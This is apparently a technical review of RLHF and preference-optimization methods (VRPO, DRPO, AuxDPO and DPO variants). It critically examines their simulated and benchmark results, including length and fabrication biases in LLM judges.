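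### Training against the worst plausible regret

The bounds so far describe policies trained on one fitted reward or preference model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make regret part of the training objective. They also take the average of people's rewards as the target and treat the fitted reward r̂ as an uncertain estimate of it. Their method chooses the policy that minimises

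max over plausible rewards r of [ max J_r(π') − J_r(π) ],

where J_r is the average reward under r. A set of plausible distributions of rewards surrounds the fitted one, within a Wasserstein distance δ for each prompt. This distance measures how far the rewards must move to turn one distribution into the other. Since J depends only on average rewards, the problem reduces to considering every reward vector within distance δ of r̂.

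Wang and colleagues solve this problem for a single prompt and an unrestricted policy. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in reward over all responses, the worst-case regret is

δ + max_i ( r̂_i − δπ_i ) − Σ π_i r̂_i,

where π_i is the probability of response i. The worst case adds the whole budget δ to one response, which has a high fitted reward but too little probability under the policy.

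In the A, B, C example, the rewards fitted with equal sampling are 1.06 for A, 1.43 for B and 0 for C. With δ = 1, always answering B has a worst-case regret of 0.63, which occurs if A's true reward is 1 higher than its fitted reward. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret, 0.43, answers B 68.5% of the time and A 31.5%. When δ is below 0.37, B's lead over A, the method always answers B. As δ becomes very large, it approaches an even split between all three answers.

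Standard distributionally robust optimisation maximises the worst-case reward instead. With δ = 1, the resulting policy would choose A and B equally often, even though B has the higher fitted reward. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the method too pessimistic. In their main experiment, they scored answers to held-out prompts with a separate reward model that stood in for the true reward. The highest average score was 1.43 for the new method, 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for standard robust optimisation.

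The worst-case regret is a guarantee only if the true average reward lies within δ of the fitted one, which the method does not verify. The method measures this distance by summing errors over every possible response to a prompt. With a million possible responses and an average error of 0.1, δ would have to be 100,000, and the policy would be almost uniform. For a language model, a useful δ is therefore too small to guarantee that this condition holds, and serves as a tuning parameter for how widely the policy spreads probability across responses.

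## Simulations in which the true reward is known

The constants in the regret bounds are often too large to predict how a method will do with a realistic number of labels, but a simulation can measure this directly. The researcher picks a reward function, computes preference probabilities from it and draws labels at random according to those probabilities. Since the reward is known, nobody has to judge the trained policy's answers, and its expected reward can be estimated by averaging the reward over them. The researcher can also make one component wrong on purpose and leave the others unchanged, which is the cleanest way to test double robustness. Synthetic labels cost almost nothing, so the researcher can repeat an experiment on many datasets and record how much the estimates vary.

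### VRPO on film reviews

Ye and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews. To create the reference policy, they fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on the training half of IMDb, a dataset of 50,000 reviews split evenly between positive and negative. Each prompt was the first five words of a review, and the reference policy wrote two continuations. The reward was the probability that a pretrained sentiment classifier assigned to the text being positive. The researchers then sampled each preference label using the Bradley-Terry formula, so the more positive text was not always labeled as preferred.

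The simulations ran VRPO with correct and incorrect versions of the auxiliary model and the reference policy. The correct auxiliary model gave the true preference probabilities, and the wrong one reversed them by predicting 1 − p\*. The wrong reference policy was Qwen2-0.5B before fine-tuning on reviews. The table gives rewards averaged over 25,000 test prompts and several sampling temperatures. The highest possible reward is 1.

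| Components of VRPO | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Both correct | about 0.95 at most temperatures |
| One correct | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Both wrong | below 0.8 |

We would expect this order from the double robustness theorem. But the theorem is about convergence, and implies that the gap between the first two rows closes as the number of labels grows, which an experiment at one sample size cannot test. The theorem also holds only if the main model is correct, and Ye and colleagues suspect that theirs was misspecified.

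Expected reward is also an indirect measure of how accurate an estimate is, because exaggerating the preference for positive text raises it. Suppose the original Qwen model produces a positive and a negative continuation together only 80% as often as the fine-tuned one. With both components wrong, VRPO's equation for such a pair is roughly

(0.73 − 0.27) + 0.8 × (0.27 − p_θ) = 0,

which gives p_θ = 0.85 when the true probability is 0.73. This estimate is worse than the correct one, but its policy would write more positive reviews. The low reward with both components wrong suggests that the errors in the experiment did not work this way.

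The wrong reference policy may have lowered the reward partly through DPO's penalty. Ye and colleagues do not state whether the original Qwen model also replaced the fine-tuned one in DPO's log-ratio. If it did, the penalty would have kept the learned policy close to a model with no special training on reviews, and some of the drop in reward would be unrelated to the accuracy of the estimate.

### Comparing VRPO with DPO

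VRPO with a correct auxiliary model has an unfair advantage over DPO because it uses the exact preference probabilities in addition to the one noisy label per pair that DPO uses. A fairer comparison uses the version of VRPO that builds its auxiliary model from DPO's estimated reward. This version also achieved a higher expected reward than DPO, which Ye and colleagues attribute to lower variance.

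That explanation is hard to reconcile with the loss function. At the minimum of DPO's loss, the records' gradient terms, (Z − p_θ)g, sum to zero. If the auxiliary model is DPO's fit at that minimum, and VRPO uses the same records and the same β, then the human-label part of VRPO's gradient at DPO's solution is this same sum. The fresh-pair part, (p̂ − p_θ)g, is also zero there because p̂ equals p_θ. DPO's solution is therefore a stationary point of VRPO's loss, and if the reward is linear in the parameters and the solution is unique, VRPO should return it. A clear gain implies that DPO had not reached its minimum or that the two training runs differed in some other way.

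A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose half of the reference policy's continuations are positive and have a reward of 1, and the other half have a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the exact solution to DPO's problem produces positive text 99.995% of the time, with a KL divergence of only 0.69 from the reference policy. In the experiment, however, DPO with β = 0.1 hardly moved away from the reference policy.

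Ye and colleagues suspect that the policy class cannot express the true reward. As evidence, they plot DPO's fitted preference probabilities, which differ substantially from the true ones. But stopping training too early would produce a similar plot. A limited policy class would also restrict VRPO, since the two losses have the same best-fitting parameter when the reference policy is correct. The limitation therefore doesn't explain why VRPO moved so much further than DPO at the same β.

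The training schedules also differed, with three passes through the data for DPO and one for VRPO. By the earlier calculation, VRPO's single pass with one fresh pair per prompt should not reduce the variance.

A method can raise its expected reward just by moving further from the reference policy, so Ye and colleagues also compared rewards at equal KL divergence. VRPO with β = 0.1 generally did better than DPO with β set to 0.1, 0.05 or 0.02. This is their best evidence for a practical advantage, although it does not identify the cause. They calculated the divergence every 50 training steps on 100 test prompts, so many of the measurements are of policies partway through training, which may not be close to the solution for any β.

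### How much variance VRPO could have removed

Because the rewards lie between 0 and 1, every preference probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even when one continuation is clearly positive and the other clearly negative, 27% of labels favour the negative one.

This leaves VRPO little to improve. If the fitted model predicts 0.50 for every pair, the average squared difference between label and prediction is 0.25, and at least 0.197 of that is label noise. The model's errors contribute at most 0.053, or 21%, and VRPO can remove only the part of that 0.053 that varies between pairs for the same prompt. A reward with a wider range would have given VRPO more variance to remove and made any benefit easier to detect.

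The number of labels is also uncertain, because the main text gives 25,000 prompts and the supplement gives 250,000. With ten times as many labels, standard errors are about a third as large, so reducing variance would matter much less for the final policy.

### DRPO's estimate of a known win probability

Xu and colleagues used the same reviews and classifier to test how accurately DRPO's estimator measures the win probability of a fixed policy. Their reward was the log-odds of the classifier's probability, which has no upper or lower limit. If the classifier gives two texts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the simulated people prefer the first 98.8% of the time, compared with 69% in the VRPO simulation.

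The reference policy was GPT-Neo-125M fine-tuned on reviews. The researchers trained a second policy with DPO and had both policies complete the same 25,000 test prompts. The second policy's win probability was 0.681. With that many comparisons, the standard error is at most about 0.003, so this figure can serve as the true value.

They then estimated the win probability from smaller sets of labelled pairs and averaged the squared error over 500 simulations. The wrong preference model returned a random number between 0 and 1 for each pair, and the wrong reference policy was again the model before fine-tuning. When both were wrong, the error hardly fell beyond 800 pairs. It was much smaller when either was correct, and close to zero at 1,500 pairs when both were correct.

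A second experiment, with the much larger Qwen2.5-7B, gives more detail. The table shows root mean squared errors, calculated from the reported mean squared errors, because they are on the same scale as the win probability.

| Records | Both correct | Only preference model wrong | Only reference policy wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.515 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.137 | 0.146 | 0.263 |
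| 2,000 | 0.026 | 0.129 | 0.116 | 0.208 |
| 3,000 | 0.020 | 0.129 | 0.092 | 0.214 |

Under double robustness, the error should go to zero in each of the first three columns. The figures support this when both components are correct and when only the reference policy is wrong. But when only the preference model is wrong, the error stops falling at about 0.13. If the squared error is a fixed squared bias plus a part proportional to 1/n, these figures imply a bias of about 0.12 that more records would not remove.

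Clipping is the most likely cause, since Xu and colleagues capped the ratios at 100 when the reference policy was correct. The random preference model predicts 0.50 on average, so without correction the estimate for the small model would be 0.18 too low. If the larger model's true win probability is similar, the correction removed only about a third of the error. DRPO caps the ratios at 2.5 when training policies, so even less of the correction remains.

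Correcting for a wrong preference model can increase the error when the preference model is right. With 500 records and the correct preference model, the direct estimator would have had an error of at most 0.022, because its value for each record lies between 0 and 1. Adding a correction based on the wrong reference policy raised the error to 0.259. When the preference model and the reference policy were both wrong, the error with 500 records was 0.515, which is worse than guessing 0.50 without any data, because that guess is never off by more than 0.50.

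The simulations with a wrong reference policy also used a lower cap, 40, so those columns differ from the others in two ways. Running every version with several caps would separate the effect of clipping from the effect of the wrong reference policy.

Xu and colleagues also interpret the low error with two correct components as support for the efficiency theorem. Under the theorem, the error approaches a specific lower bound, so it isn't a test of efficiency to show that the error is lower than in three versions deliberately given at least one incorrect component. The researchers could have estimated the bound and compared it with the error, since the true preferences and both policies are available in a simulation.

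The experiment estimates the win probability of a policy trained with DPO, so it doesn't test DRPO's regret bound either. A direct test would train policies with DRPO under the same four conditions and measure their true win probabilities.

### AuxDPO with three responses

The bandit experiments of Gopalan and colleagues use the earlier example with one prompt, three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ. A bandit is a decision problem with a fixed set of options and no later consequences. The researchers tested DPO, AuxDPO, IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO designed to raise the probability of the preferred response in each pair. The reference policy has an average reward of 1, and θ should be negative.

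| Method | θ, unbalanced data | Average reward | θ, equal counts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.97 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| DPOP | 0.10 | 0.97 | not reported | not reported |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

The DPO results show the two failures described earlier, dependence on the comparison counts and a possible fall in average reward. IPO lowers average reward less than DPO does on the unbalanced data, but it also raises it less when the counts are equal. In both cases, IPO changes the policy in the same direction as DPO, but by less.

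AuxDPO gives the same answer for both datasets, as its derivation implies. That answer is exactly the natural-gradient step, −0.5/β with β = 1. At this β, the step is half as long as the exact two-stage solution, whose average reward is 1.42. AuxDPO therefore improves on the reference policy but falls well short of two-stage training with the true reward.

Gopalan and colleagues must have used the reference policy's probabilities in the condition on the offsets to get −0.50 from the unbalanced data, because averaging over the responses in the dataset would have left θ undetermined. The experiment therefore supports the idealised method but provides little evidence about the practical version for language models.

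### Variance over repeated datasets

None of the three studies measured the variance of a learned reward or policy over repeated datasets, which VRPO is supposed to reduce. Ye and colleagues measured rewards in the film-review experiment but reported no repeated training runs. Xu and colleagues repeated their simulation, but they reported mean squared error, which combines variance with bias, and their estimator evaluates a fixed policy instead of learning one. The AuxDPO results match a calculation with the exact preference probabilities, so there is no random variation to measure. Gopalan and colleagues used 20 random seeds in a separate benchmark experiment.

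A direct test of VRPO would need many datasets. The 250,000 prompts in Ye and colleagues' supplement would make ten datasets of 25,000, but a variance estimated from ten values has a standard error of about 47%. With 1,000 datasets, the standard error would be about 4.5%, small enough to detect a 20% reduction in variance. Training a language model a thousand times is impractical, but fitting a linear reward to fixed features of the reviews takes very little computing. A linear model would also satisfy the theorem's conditions much better than a full network, and its best-fitting parameter could be calculated almost exactly.

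### What synthetic labels leave out

All three studies draw their labels from a Bradley-Terry model with a single reward, so their simulated annotators never have cyclic preferences or disagree about what makes a good answer. The experiments can therefore test what happens when the reward class, the reference policy or the auxiliary model is wrong, but not what happens when no reward explains people's preferences, which is the failure that Ye and colleagues and Xu and colleagues emphasise in their introductions.

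Simulations can avoid this limitation. A researcher could draw labels from several simulated annotators, some of whom like long reviews and some short ones, and compute every win probability exactly. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues included preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model, but they examined only the ordinary fit.

These simulations also cannot detect errors in the known reward. They treat the classifier's score as correct by definition, so a policy that produces odd phrases the classifier rates highly counts as successful, even if no reader would call the result a positive review.

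## Benchmark comparisons on human-labelled data

Human-labelled data has no known reward to measure a policy against, so researchers usually compare two trained models. Both start from the same language model, train on the same human comparisons and answer the same held-out prompts. A third language model, the judge, picks the better answer to each prompt. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its answer, so it measures agreement with the judge, and agreement with people only indirectly.

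### VRPO on dialogues

Ye and colleagues tested VRPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data, where each record contains a conversation, two candidate replies and a human choice between them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to imitate both replies and used it as the reference policy. The auxiliary model was a general preference model built from the same base model and data, so VRPO had no additional human labels. GPT-4o-mini judged which reply was more helpful, with the order of the replies shuffled.

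The competitors included the supervised model (SFT), DPO and seven other methods. Four of the seven change the loss or the role of the reference policy:

- DPO-hinge uses the loss max(0, 1 − gap), where the gap is the fitted reward of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. A record has no further effect once its gap exceeds 1.
- IPO, described earlier, regresses the gap in log-ratios towards a fixed target.
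- Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) saves memory by replacing the reference policy with a uniform one.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) has no reference policy and adds a penalty to supervised training, based on the odds of the preferred and rejected replies.

The other three allow for wrong labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO) gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite label a weight of ε. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the loss on the opposite label instead:

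[ (1 − ε) ℓ(Z) − ε ℓ(1 − Z) ] / (1 − 2ε).

If each label flips with probability ε, the average of this expression over the flips equals the loss on the original label. With ε = 0.1, the recorded label has weight 1.125 and the opposite label −0.125. Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO) gives less weight to records that the model fits badly, because their labels are more likely to be wrong. For rDPO and Dr. DPO, Ye and colleagues used a flip rate of 0.1, which earlier work had found best on these data, and left most other settings at their defaults.

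They also tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions, where a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo always compared their answers with the supervised model's. The last column gives the estimated win rate if the answers were equally long.

| Method | VRPO's win rate over it, HH | Its win rate over SFT, AlpacaEval | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRPO | – | 93.8% | 92.95% |
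| Dr. DPO | 53–64% | 90.9% | 92.16% |
| rDPO | 59–72% | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| cDPO | 68–81% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| DPO | 78–81% | 84.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 75–81% | 78.9% | 78.3% |
| DPO-hinge | 81–84% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| CPO | 85–95% | 71.3% | 73.6% |
| ORPO | 94–98% | 53.9% | 75.9% |

The ranges cover five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. VRPO's lead over DPO hardly changes with temperature, but its lead over Dr. DPO falls from 64% at temperature 0 to 53% at temperature 1.

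The evidence from AlpacaEval that VRPO beats Dr. DPO is weak, and Dr. DPO needs neither an auxiliary model nor extra responses. VRPO beat the supervised model on about 23 more prompts than Dr. DPO did. This difference of 2.9 percentage points is about two standard errors if we treat the two win rates as independent. After the length adjustment, the difference is 0.8 points, less than one standard error. The evidence that VRPO beats DPO is much stronger, with a lead of 9.7 points before the adjustment and about 9 after it.

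The high win rates on AlpacaEval also reflect a weak baseline. The benchmark normally compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. When Xu and colleagues ran it that way for DRPO, every method had a low win rate, and they used the supervised model's answers for comparison instead. That model had learned to imitate rejected replies as well as preferred ones.

### Smaller gains for summaries and two-stage training

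For summaries of Reddit posts, Ye and colleagues used a public one-billion-parameter supervised model, trained on a filtered version of the data, as the reference policy. This was not the model that generated the labelled summaries. VRPO still won more than half of its comparisons with DPO and with the supervised model, but by a smaller margin than on the dialogues.

Ye and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on summaries mainly to the mismatched reference policy. DPO also improved little on the supervised model in this task, which they take as further evidence of a mismatch. But they also gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, different instructions for the two tasks. Because it preferred summaries with more detail, even irrelevant detail, they told it to favour short summaries without unnecessary detail. For dialogues, they asked only which reply was more helpful. If VRPO tends to produce longer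 and more detailed answers, the stricter instructions could explain part of the smaller gain. The reference policy for the dialogues also only imitated the models that wrote the replies, so the two tasks don't strictly compare a correct reference policy with a wrong one.

Ye and colleagues also tested two-stage VRPO with PPO and with GRPO. They compared each resulting policy head-to-head with one trained by the same algorithm on an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward.

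| Temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRPO reward with PPO, against PPO | 48% | 60% | 62% | 58% | 64% |
| Row labelled "GRPO vs. VR-GRPO" | – | 52% | 59% | 77% | – |

With PPO, VRPO's average win rate is 58%, far below the roughly 80% for one-stage VRPO against DPO. The GRPO row is ambiguous because its label conflicts with the text. In the other tables, the win rate is for the method named first, which here would be ordinary GRPO. The text gives the same figures as wins for the VRPO version. The text is probably right, but if the label is correct, the VRPO version lost at all three temperatures.

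### DRPO on summaries and dialogues

Xu and colleagues trained DRPO on the same two datasets, with the same starting models for summaries and the same base model for dialogues. They tried both a general preference model and a Bradley-Terry model, which also supplied the reward for PPO. The judge was GPT-4o according to the main text but GPT-4o-mini according to the appendix.

On summaries, both versions beat PPO and DPO substantially. The Bradley-Terry version also beat seven variants of DPO, including RSO, which uses a reward model to select sampled responses for training.

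| Opponent on summaries | DRPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 57.5% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| IPO | 98.5% |

All seven figures are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests the researchers used 200 test prompts. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the comparison with ORPO runs from about 51% to 64%. Xu and colleagues searched for good PPO settings but left DPO and most of its variants at their defaults. The win rate over IPO is so high, at 98.5%, that IPO's default settings may have been unsuitable.

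The DRPO paper concludes that DRPO is robust to a wrong reference policy and suggests that a wrong reference policy weakened DPO and its variants. If that were the main cause, methods without a learned reference policy should have done relatively well. One such method, ORPO, was the strongest competitor, but another, CPO, lost 90% of its comparisons, so the results only partly support this explanation.

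On dialogues, DRPO with the general preference model did best. DRPO with the Bradley-Terry model performed about as well as DPO and beat PPO 57% of the time. PPO was hard to train on these data. If the reward model was trained for too long, the policy collapsed into repeating high-reward tokens. Xu and colleagues therefore used a reward model trained for only one epoch, with an accuracy of 72.1%, and the lowest of three learning rates.

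On AlpacaEval, DRPO with the general preference model beat the supervised model 84.8% of the time, or 86.4% after the length adjustment. The baseline figures match those of Ye and colleagues, so we can compare the two methods. Out of 805 prompts, DRPO won about six more than DPO and about 72 fewer than VRPO. Xu and colleagues call DRPO comparable to the variants designed for noisy labels, but it was six points, or nearly four standard errors, behind Dr. DPO. They expect a preference model that allows for label noise to improve DRPO, but did not test one.

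### AuxDPO without a judge

Gopalan and colleagues evaluated their models on tests with known answers instead of using language-model judges. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but the experiments provide less evidence about human labels because the training data was either UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from a language model, or 80% of the test benchmark itself.

One benchmark, MMLU-Pro, contains about 12,000 ten-option questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. The researchers turned it into preference data by pairing each question's correct answer with a wrong one. For the language model Llama3.1-8B, they also measured how often its own generated answer was correct.

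| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO's 12-point lead over DPO in the first row is too large to come from the random choice of questions, given how many there were, but it could still come from a single lucky training run.

A second measure is whether the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Gopalan and colleagues used it to test three models on MMLU-Pro and RewardBench 2, which has about 1,870 prompts with good and bad responses. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them, Llama3.2-1B trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

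These gains are percentage changes from the original accuracy rather than percentage points. For Llama3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback, the gains on MMLU-Pro are 8.16% for DPO and 14.28% for AuxDPO. These equal 4/49 and 7/49, so the original accuracy was probably 49%, about what guessing between two answers would give. DPO would then have reached 53% and AuxDPO 56%. That 3-point difference is much smaller than the 12-point difference for generated answers, where accuracy also depends on how reliably the model states an answer in the expected form.

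Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of each model they trained, from small add-on matrices in one layer to the whole network. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds and report that AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when few parameters were trained. Their theory predicts this, because a smaller policy class can express fewer rewards. Since this prediction is more specific than a higher average score, the result is the best evidence in these experiments that AuxDPO works for the stated reason.

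### What could explain VRPO's gains

Ye and colleagues attribute VRPO's gains on dialogues mainly to lower variance. They built VRPO on the hinge loss, but DPO-hinge, which uses that loss too, won only 40–46% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO, so the hinge loss alone does not explain VRPO's success.

But VRPO differs from DPO-hinge in other ways. It learns from the predictions of the general preference model, which may have captured patterns that a Bradley-Terry model cannot. It also trains on fresh responses from the reference policy, which are closer than the dataset's replies to what the trained model will produce. Either difference could improve the policy without reducing variance. VRPO may also move further from the reference policy at the same β, as it did with the film reviews, but Ye and colleagues do not report the KL divergence for the dialogue models.

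Variance reduction is unlikely to explain a gain this large. In the earlier examples, VRPO removed only 9% to 18% of the variance, which is equivalent to adding 10% or 20% more labels. That seems too little to make a model win 80% of comparisons. By the earlier Monte Carlo argument, the single fresh pair per record that VRPO used may not have reduced the variance at all.

The theorem on variance also assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, but the hinge loss has a corner. With unlimited data, and if the gap for each pair can be chosen freely, the hinge loss sets the gap to 1 whenever a majority prefers the first response, whether that majority is 51% or 99%. The experiment therefore estimated something different from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry parameter in the theory.

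On dialogues, DRPO beat DPO only when it used a general preference model instead of a Bradley-Terry one. The base model and training data were the same, so the gain seems to have come from the more flexible preference model. But on summaries, DRPO also did well with the Bradley-Terry model, so the choice of preference model does not explain all of the results.

Extra responses could also matter. PPO already trains on fresh responses, so they give two-stage VRPO less of an advantage over PPO. Two-stage VRPO's win rate was also much lower than one-stage VRPO's, averaging 58%. This is consistent with fresh responses helping one-stage VRPO, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

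Further training runs could separate these explanations:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| DPO-hinge with all labels against DPO-hinge with half of them | How many comparisons a model wins by halving the variance |
| DPO-hinge with the auxiliary model's predictions in place of human labels | The value of the auxiliary model's knowledge |
| The same, on fresh responses instead of the recorded replies | The additional value of fresh responses |
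| VRPO with 1, 4 and 16 fresh pairs per record | Whether the gain grows as the Monte Carlo noise falls |
| VRPO and DPO at equal KL divergence | Whether VRPO wins by moving further from the reference policy |

The first comparison needs no new method, and its result would limit how much of the 80% win rate could be due to lower variance. For example, if a model trained on all the labels beat one trained on half of them only 55% of the time, most of VRPO's gain would have to come from something else.

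### What the judge rewards

An automatic judge is useful only if its choices resemble those of the people the model is supposed to please. Ye and colleagues publish several of GPT-4o-mini's judgements, and some of the reasons given in them are wrong.

In one conversation, a user tells the assistant that Facebook's new name is Meta. DPO's model accepts the correction in 20 words. VRPO's model uses 61 and adds that "Meta" is the Greek word for "metamorphosis", which is false because the Greek word means "after" or "beyond". GPT-4o-mini still chose VRPO's answer, citing its "additional background and reasoning". Ye and colleagues also present the background as an advantage. DPO's answer is flawed too, because it includes a claim to have looked up the name on Wikipedia.

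In another example, the user asks how fast a hummingbird moves its wings. The answer from DPO's model compares the bird with an aeroplane that flaps its wings, and the judge rightly criticises this. The answer from VRPO's model includes the claim that humans can flap their arms about 12 times a second, and the judge calls the answer accurate. In a comparison of the two-stage versions, the VRPO-trained model's answer attributes the bird's speed to "sorel muscles", which do not exist, and the judge praises its explanation of the bird's biology.

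Xu and colleagues publish a similar case for summaries. A Reddit user describes spending two weeks looking for a younger pupil with an impressive name, who thought the search was a hazing ritual. DRPO's summary says the search took four weeks and adds that the pupil was "devastated", which is not in the post. The judge preferred this summary and mentioned neither error. DPO's summary was worse. It said the search lasted four years, so the judge may still have made the right choice.

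The researchers picked these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often the judge makes such mistakes. But they suggest that it favours answers with more explanation, whether or not the explanation is true. Such a bias can produce a large win rate. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer 75% of the time regardless of quality, and one model writes the longer answer to 90% of prompts. That model will win 70% of the comparisons even if its answers are no better.

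Length alone probably does not explain VRPO's lead over DPO, which barely changed on AlpacaEval after the length adjustment. Length matters more for ORPO, whose win rate rose from 54% to 76% after the adjustment. Ye and colleagues did not adjust for length on the HH prompts, where VRPO beat ORPO at least 94% of the time. The adjustment also cannot detect invented facts, because it treats true and false sentences of equal length the same.

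Another concern is that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was instructed to choose the more helpful reply, whereas annotators labelled some of the HH conversations for harmlessness. If a user asks for something dangerous, annotators may prefer a refusal, which a judge looking only for helpfulness could mark down.

About 95% of the time, GPT-4o-mini also preferred VRPO's answers to the replies that annotators had chosen. Those replies were only the better of two, so a newer model may well improve on them. But the figure could also mean that the judge's criteria differ from the annotators'. Measuring how often GPT-4o-mini agrees with the human labels on the held-out pairs would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Ye and colleagues don't report this.

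### Repetition, independence and scale

The VRPO and DRPO comparisons have no confidence intervals or repeated training runs, and all the evaluators were language models. For a win rate of 53%, such as VRPO's over Dr. DPO at temperature 1, a 95% confidence interval would exclude 50% only with about 1,070 prompts or more. That interval would account only for variation from the choice of prompts. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds can also produce models of different quality, and testing one pair of models at five temperatures does not measure that variation. The AlpacaEval results have the same limitation because they use the same trained models.

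The VRPO and DRPO papers share four authors and their baseline results, so they do not confirm each other independently. In a stronger test, another group would train its own baselines, tune every method with the same effort and ask people to judge a random sample of the answers.

The models in these two sets of experiments had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues state that limited hardware kept them from testing much larger ones. Larger models could change the results because they should leave less reward misspecification for AuxDPO or VRPO to deal with. Annotators would still disagree, though, so a method that helps with misspecified preferences could keep its advantage. Repeating the comparisons at several model sizes would show which kind of misspecification matters more.
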